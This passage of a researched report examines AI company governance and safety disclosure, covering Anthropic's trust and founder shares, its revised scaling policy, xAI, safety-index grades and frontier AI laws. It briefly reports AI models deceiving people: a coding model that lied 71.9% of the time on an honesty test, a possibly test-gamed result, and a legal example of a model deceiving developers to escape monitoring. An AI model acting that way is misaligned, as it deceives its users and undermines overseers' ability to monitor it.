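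After a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

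The trial therefore did not establish whether raising money had harmed safety work. Musk accused OpenAI of failing to prioritise safety, and each side accused the other of caring more about money than the public, according to CTV News. Altman described talks in 2017 in which Musk wanted control of any for-profit company they created. In a 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Musk wrote that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year. On this evidence, the founders disagreed more about who should control the money than about whether they needed it.

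### Anthropic's trust and its founders' shares

Anthropic's founders, who knew OpenAI's structure from working there, designed a company that had ordinary shareholders but limited their votes. It had five classes of shares when it went public in November 2026. The table is based on Anthropic's filing and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

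| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | None |
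| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic created it to give directors a reason to weigh the public interest when their decisions could affect the wider world. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and they advise the company's leaders on major decisions.

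In October 2026 Anthropic's trust had four trustees: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, a national security expert, a former head of the US central bank and an astrophysicist. None of them is mainly an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that a fifth trustee left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees have no financial stake in the company while they serve, but one who hopes for a job there might be reluctant to defy it.

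A trust with the right to choose most of a company's directors can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, lists the company's directors as of early October, when one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

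The full extent of the trust's power is unclear because its governing agreement was secret for years. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions. The charter that loops examined gave the trust a right to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then object through the directors it had elected, so the reported power to block decisions may have been no more than that.

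Shareholders can apparently overrule the trust as well. Lawyers who worked on its design wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority could change it without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe", and the required majority was to grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that an earlier charter set one threshold at 85% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares, but it is unclear whether that clause was the failsafe. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as now allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the stock market listing moved this power from investors towards people who work at Anthropic.

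The founders' single Class F share also outvotes the public on most other matters. If the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all the directors they elect in one year. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the purpose of the extra voting power was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Existing shareholders had to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

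Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the public-benefit duty might make some investors pay less. Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors will evidently give up control if they want to own part of a company badly enough. A neolab without revenue could not count on the same terms.

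Votes are only one source of pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The commitments run for years, and Anthropic can leave some of them early, including its SpaceX contract, but it has to keep increasing its sales to pay for what it has ordered. Amazon and Google have no votes in the company, but they supply much of its compute.

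### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits that promise.

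In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace an exception to the old promise through the policy's earlier versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But many readers had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

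Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. The company previously started from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors lagged behind, whereas it now starts from looser ones that it will tighten if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

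Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they were weak evidence for persuading others to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It also argued in the policy that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This argument resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a team that is careful alone may lose.

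Williams and Freund largely accept this argument and doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have caused a public scandal, and a real pause would have sent governments a strong signal. A report in which the company says the risks are too high but explains why it is going ahead would have neither effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes critics who believe that Anthropic broke its word and that AI companies' safety promises are now worthless.

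One reasonable reply to the critics is that if Anthropic would have used its exception anyway, openly dropping the promise was more honest than keeping it. But a company that expects to break a promise could also try harder to keep it. Anthropic also agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months, including on models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks, though it mostly assesses itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same main parts.

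Investors are not known to have asked for the change. Anthropic's announcement does not mention them, and Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider its reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round 12 days earlier, but nothing published connects the round to the change. Competition is the better-supported explanation, though it is hard to separate completely from investor pressure, because a company that falls behind its rivals also loses customers and finds it harder to raise money.

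The trust did not prevent the change, and nothing suggests that it tried to. Under the previous policy, the board had to approve amendments after consulting the trust. Version 3.0 adds a requirement that both the board and the trust approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that a model adds little to the risk from its rivals' models. Thinking Machines used a similar argument when it released Inkling, but it has not described any comparable outside approval.

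### xAI's brief time as a benefit corporation

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation with the goal of a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Peterson first reported the structure in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of the company's performance and a public report, according to The Decoder. xAI is not known to have published one.

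xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024 without announcing it. The change became widely known more than a year later, when CNBC reported on Nevada's records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk's lawyer still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing in May 2025.

xAI raised $6 billion in the same month that it dropped the status. That makes it reasonable to ask whether investors wanted the change, but no report says they did, and Musk had enough control to make it for his own reasons. He was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its public mission. Whatever the motive, the legal duty disappeared without a public argument, whereas OpenAI needed more than a year of negotiation with two attorneys general to change its structure.

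### Founder control at Thinking Machines and Discovery Loop

At Thinking Machines, Murati has reportedly relied on her own voting power rather than an outside guardian. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on the board counts for one more than all the other directors' votes combined. Investors with board seats would therefore be unable to outvote her on decisions such as whether to postpone a model.

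Reports do not explain who could remove Mira Murati, how long the arrangement lasts or whether some decisions, such as a sale, need investors' consent. Her control did not stop several co-founders from leaving, and it does not give the company money for compute. If Thinking Machines runs short of money, investors can still ask her to give up some of her votes in exchange for new funding.

Founder control protects safety only as far as the founder wants it to. In the two-task model, it may weaken investors' rewards for capability, but it doesn't increase the founder's own concern for safety. Sutskever could turn down Meta's offer for SSI because the decision was largely his, but Musk's control of xAI made it just as easy to drop a public purpose. Anthropic's arrangement is somewhat safer because seven founders share the votes and the trust chooses most of the directors, but the founders might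 all agree to take a risk that outsiders would reject.

Founders can also change their minds, sell their companies or become less careful as a rival catches up. An employee who joins a laboratory because its founder cares about safety has no legal claim if that happens.

Discovery Loop has been a public benefit corporation from the start, so its investors accepted that status when they bought their shares. This avoids the conflict OpenAI had with investors who wanted a different structure. How much the status helps safety depends partly on the benefit named in the charter. If the purpose is to speed up scientific discovery, for example, a director could cite it as a reason to move faster. The company has not announced an independent trust, a safety committee or a rule about who can stop its automated research.

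### Which structures have changed a decision

The table compares what each arrangement could do to limit investors with what it is known to have done.

| Arrangement | Limit on investors on paper | Known effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | Returns above a set multiple went to the nonprofit | None known; OpenAI dropped it when raising money |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | Investors could not choose or remove directors | Removed the chief executive for less than a week |
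| State supervision of OpenAI | Officials could oppose a restructuring | Kept the nonprofit in control in 2025 |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees choose most directors | None known, apart from the directors it chose |
| Anthropic's founder share | Founders outvote other shareholders | None known; it dates from November 2026 |
| xAI's benefit status | Directors had a public purpose to consider | None known |
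| Murati's board vote | She can outvote the other directors | None known |
| Discovery Loop's benefit status | Directors must balance profit and a public benefit | None known |

A trust that can replace directors may protect safety work without ever using that power, because managers would avoid proposals they expected it to reject. Outsiders would then see no conflict, but they would also see none if the trustees agreed to everything. Anthropic could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing a summary of the occasions when the trust's advice changed a plan.

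There is better evidence for written safety policies than for most of these structures. Anthropic says that its original framework led it to develop filters for dangerous requests, which it began using in May 2025. This change to its safety work came from a rule about what had to happen before a launch. The company later rewrote that rule easily, with its own board's approval.

None of the arrangements in the table sets aside money, staff or compute for safety. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. A neolab could put such a minimum into its agreement with investors at its first large funding round, when a famous founder has the most choice of investors. OpenAI's promise of 20% suggests that the agreement would also need to define the share in a way that still makes sense after the company has grown, and give someone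 outside the management the power to demand it.

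## What ratings, published policies and disclosure laws reveal

Outsiders can hold a company to a safety promise only if they can find out whether the company is keeping it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of what AI companies do and disclose about safety. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies but none of the six neolabs.

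The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire for each company. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, judging companies against fixed standards rather than ranking them. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average across the six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

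| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
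| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers may have given the experts more to give them credit for. Companies that do more about safety may also be more willing to describe it. The institute acknowledges that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice, so a low grade can reflect either.

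### Why the index left out the neolabs

The institute chose companies mainly from Arena, a public ranking of AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Thinking Machines released its first model in July and Reflection AI in October, so neither had a model to rank in April. A later edition could include them, but SSI will not appear in any model ranking until it releases a model.

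The institute has made an exception to its selection rules before. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of the company's sustained investment in research aimed at superintelligence, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. The same reasoning could justify grading SSI.

SSI would probably get a very low grade, whatever the quality of its research. Several indicators use test scores that require a public model, and most of the others depend on what a company publishes or tells the institute. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. SSI is unlikely to get credit on that indicator because it was founded to build superintelligence.

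### Why the grades cannot isolate the effect of investors' money

Venture-backed companies are at both ends of the index. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have raised large sums from private investors, came first and second, while Mistral, which also raised venture capital, came last. Meta and Alibaba, which can fund AI from the profits of their other businesses, got a D+ and a D-.

This does not show that investors' money is harmless, because the companies also differ in age, size, country and what their leaders believe, and nine companies are far too few to separate these influences. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, while Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of their concern about safety. That difference could explain much of the gap between the two companies even if their investors behaved identically.

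Tracking one company over time would be more informative, because its country and founders usually stay the same. xAI's grade fell from a D in the winter 2025 edition to an F in the summer of 2026. But xAI failed to return the questionnaire for the first time since the first edition, and the institute had added two indicators, so xAI's safety work may have worsened less than the grade suggests.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally. Google DeepMind and Meta do not need venture investors to fund their models, so competition explains the shared retreat better than investor pressure does, although investors may have added to the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI.

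### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

A safety framework is easier to compare than a company's whole record because it is a single document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them.

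Each criterion has a checklist. For one criterion, the raters check whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework that does not mention a criterion gets 0%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

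The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

The gap was widest on responsibility, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%. Only Anthropic described anything close to a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. A neolab could adopt some of these measures with little effort. A laboratory with 43 employees may not need an audit department, but it can decide and record who has the power to stop a training run.

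Wealthy companies did not always have strong frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%. Nvidia, the neolabs' most active investor, has invested in four of the six but scored only 16%, so its framework does not give them a demanding example to follow.

The scores cover only companies' written policies, so a company with careful staff but a vague document would score badly. The standard is also deliberately higher than anything the AI industry has reached. SaferAI, the nonprofit where the researchers work, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause.

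Stelling and colleagues also list six organisations that promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 but had not published one. Most were start-ups, including Mistral and Inflection AI. Start-ups may have less time for such work, although Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Cohere and Magic also depended on investors and published theirs.

### xAI's disputed limit on dishonest models

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks such policies. The fuller version came in August, six months after xAI's own deadline. Meanwhile, in July, xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed itself to sharing test results. Stelling and colleagues add that the draft contained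 specific limits on dangerous capabilities, that the final version removed them, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking.

The final framework did set one clear limit, which was that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time.

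That last result is only just within the limit, so it is worth a closer look, for the same reason that Caskey and Ozel studied companies that had only just met their profit forecasts. xAI may have worked hard to make the model more honest, or the model may only have become better at this test. An outside tester could investigate this by using a similar set of unpublished questions.

A company can also be tempted to understate what its model can do instead of changing the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found those capabilities, its policy could have required it to slow down while its rivals continued. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

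Karnofsky's account partly supports a 2024 prediction that Gallagher quotes. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and compute suppliers would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Karnofsky confirms the commercial pressure, but he describes the disadvantages of falling behind and does not mention a demand from any investor or supplier.

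### Magic's early policy

Magic, a San Francisco start-up that builds AI for programming, shows that a small company can publish a framework early. It had about two dozen employees when it released its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024, seven months before the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. It announced $320 million of new funding the following month, so the policy evidently did not deter investors.

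Magic kept its early costs low by postponing most of its safety work. It promised to build a full system of tests for dangerous abilities once its models could solve more than half the problems on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. Until then, it mainly had to track its scores. Other small laboratories could copy this approach, but it would fail if a model became dangerous in a way that a programming test did not detect.

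Stelling and colleagues gave Magic's policy 11%, ranking it tenth of the twelve. They assessed only the document, not whether Magic kept its promises or how the company has fared since. Magic's example therefore shows that a start-up can find time to write a policy, but not that it can follow one easily.

A neolab writing a safety policy today has more help than Magic did. METR's *Published company policies* provides an example framework for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, and METR offers to advise laboratories on their policies.

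### What the six neolabs have disclosed

None of the six neolabs was among the twelve companies with a framework in the study by Stelling and colleagues, although Reflection AI has since said that it has one. In the table, "none found" means that nothing is publicly known, although the company may have something internally. A dash marks an open question and should not count against the company. Only "no public model" means that there is nothing to disclose, because model cards are normally published when a model is released.

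| Company | Safety framework | Model card | Outside testing | Safety research | Named safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | None found | No public model | None found | None found | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Has described its approach and promised a fuller framework | Two | Four organisations tested Inkling | Has described a project on training data | – |
| Reflection AI | Yes, according to its job advertisement | Safety report on Beam, according to the same advertisement | Partnership with Andon Labs; timing unclear | Planned | Has advertised the post; no name found |
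| Ineffable Intelligence | – | No public model | – | – | – |
| AMI Labs | – | No public model | – | – | – |
| Discovery Loop | – | No public model | – | – | – |

The two companies that release models have disclosed the most, partly because businesses that want to use a model need to know how it behaves. A company that has not released a model has no users who need a model card. SSI has kept its work secret, so the difference in disclosure does not show that Thinking Machines does more safety research.

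### When California's law applies to a company without revenue

Disclosure laws could fill some of these gaps, but most American ones depend partly on a company's revenue. The most important, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

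Because money from selling shares is not revenue, SSI could spend all of its roughly $8 billion on one model and still not qualify as a large frontier developer.

| California requirement | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risks on release | No | Yes |
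| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
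| Civil penalty for breaking the disclosure rules | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row weakens several of the others. A smaller frontier developer has to report incidents and publish basic facts, but the section on civil penalties mentions only large developers. Staff who suffer retaliation can sue either kind of company, so whistleblower protection may be the strongest part of the law for a neolab.

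California's legislators left smaller companies out because, they wrote, they wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged that such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. According to a California State Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. Based on FutureSearch's revenue estimate, Thinking Machines could soon have passed that lower threshold, but it is still well short of the final threshold of $500 million.

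A large investor's revenue could in theory put a neolab in the upper tier if the investor counts as an affiliate, and Steptoe suggests that major investors might. The law defines an affiliate as an entity that controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, so Nvidia's minority stakes would not normally qualify. If Nvidia bought Reflection AI outright, Nvidia's revenue would put Reflection far over the threshold. A licence-and-hire deal might avoid this because Reflection would remain a separate company, but Nvidia would have its own duties for any frontier model the hired team later trained.

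### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment affected neolabs considerably because it changed the definition of a large developer. The legislature had originally set a threshold of $100 million in compute spending for training frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final law uses California's revenue test instead. Reflection pays $100 million in rent for processors roughly every three weeks, but may not earn that much in a year. Compute spending is a better sign than revenue that a laboratory might be building something dangerous.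 Revenue is a better sign that it can afford lawyers and auditors, but a neolab with billions of dollars from investors can also afford them.

The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator will have broad powers to write detailed rules.

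Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The state will be the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit and safety framework requirements start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

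New York and Illinois will also make large developers file ownership information with the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These filings could reveal something about who influences a neolab, but only after its revenue passes $500 million.

### Europe's lower threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes, regardless of the developer's revenue, that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that puts such a model on the European market must test it, reduce the main risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the company releases the weights free of charge.

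Companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. This helps regulators more than the public, because companies can comply without publishing the full framework. The code also lets small companies comply in simpler ways.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with almost no revenue, the limit is €15 million, which Reflection spends on rent in a few days. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale or distribution in Europe is probably the more serious threat.

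### The rules applied to SSI and Reflection AI

SSI has not disclosed how much compute it has used. If it has started training a model above California's threshold, it is a frontier developer, but it does not have to publish even basic facts about the model until it releases it to someone else. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as a release, so SSI could argue that it may let a supplier or prospective investor try a model privately without publishing anything.

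SSI would still have to report some incidents that happen inside the company. For example, it would have to report a model that deceived its developers to escape their monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and made a catastrophe materially more likely. SSI would not have to send California regular summaries of the risks from its internal systems, the only systems it has, and the state keeps such summaries confidential anyway. In Europe, the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so SSI probably has no duties under it until it prepares a release.

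Reflection released Beam's weights to everyone, which clearly counts as making a model available, but it is less clear whether training Beam took enough computation to meet the legal thresholds. One four-week training stage used 10,500 processors. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, which is a fairly generous assumption, that stage took about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That is a quarter of California's threshold but more than twice Europe's. Other training stages also count, so Beam's total could be above or below California's threshold.

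Even if Beam is above the threshold, Reflection's revenue is too low for California to require a safety framework or test results. The company would only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports, so its safety report on Beam goes beyond what the state requires. If Reflection offers Beam in Europe, by contrast, European law would probably require it to test the model and manage its risks.

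A large developer also has some freedom to choose what it promises. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and without binding safeguards. An auditor could confirm that the company had followed such a document without learning much about the company's safety. Gallagher wants independent experts to write minimum standards, as they do in accounting. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, sees the law's flexibility as arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for officials to define best practices.

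### Attempts to override the state laws

California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The second exception could matter to Reflection because it has agreements with the energy and defence departments.

By the end of November 2026 no federal statute had overridden the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal government had tried to override them through a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, recommendations to Congress, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

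Congress could override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would do this while giving the federal government power to stop a model's release. In the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have introduced a bill that would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January, which may improve that proposal's chances.

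An earlier draft by the same two representatives would have left neolabs with fewer duties than they have now. It would have counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. SSI would have had no duties under the draft's frontier rules, and neither would Reflection if it earned the $35 million a year that FutureSearch forecasts. Thinking Machines probably earns enough to have been covered.

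California may extend its rules to more neolabs. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer still covers "well-resourced" companies. The department could propose counting money from investors or spending on compute as well as revenue, but the legislature would have to agree.
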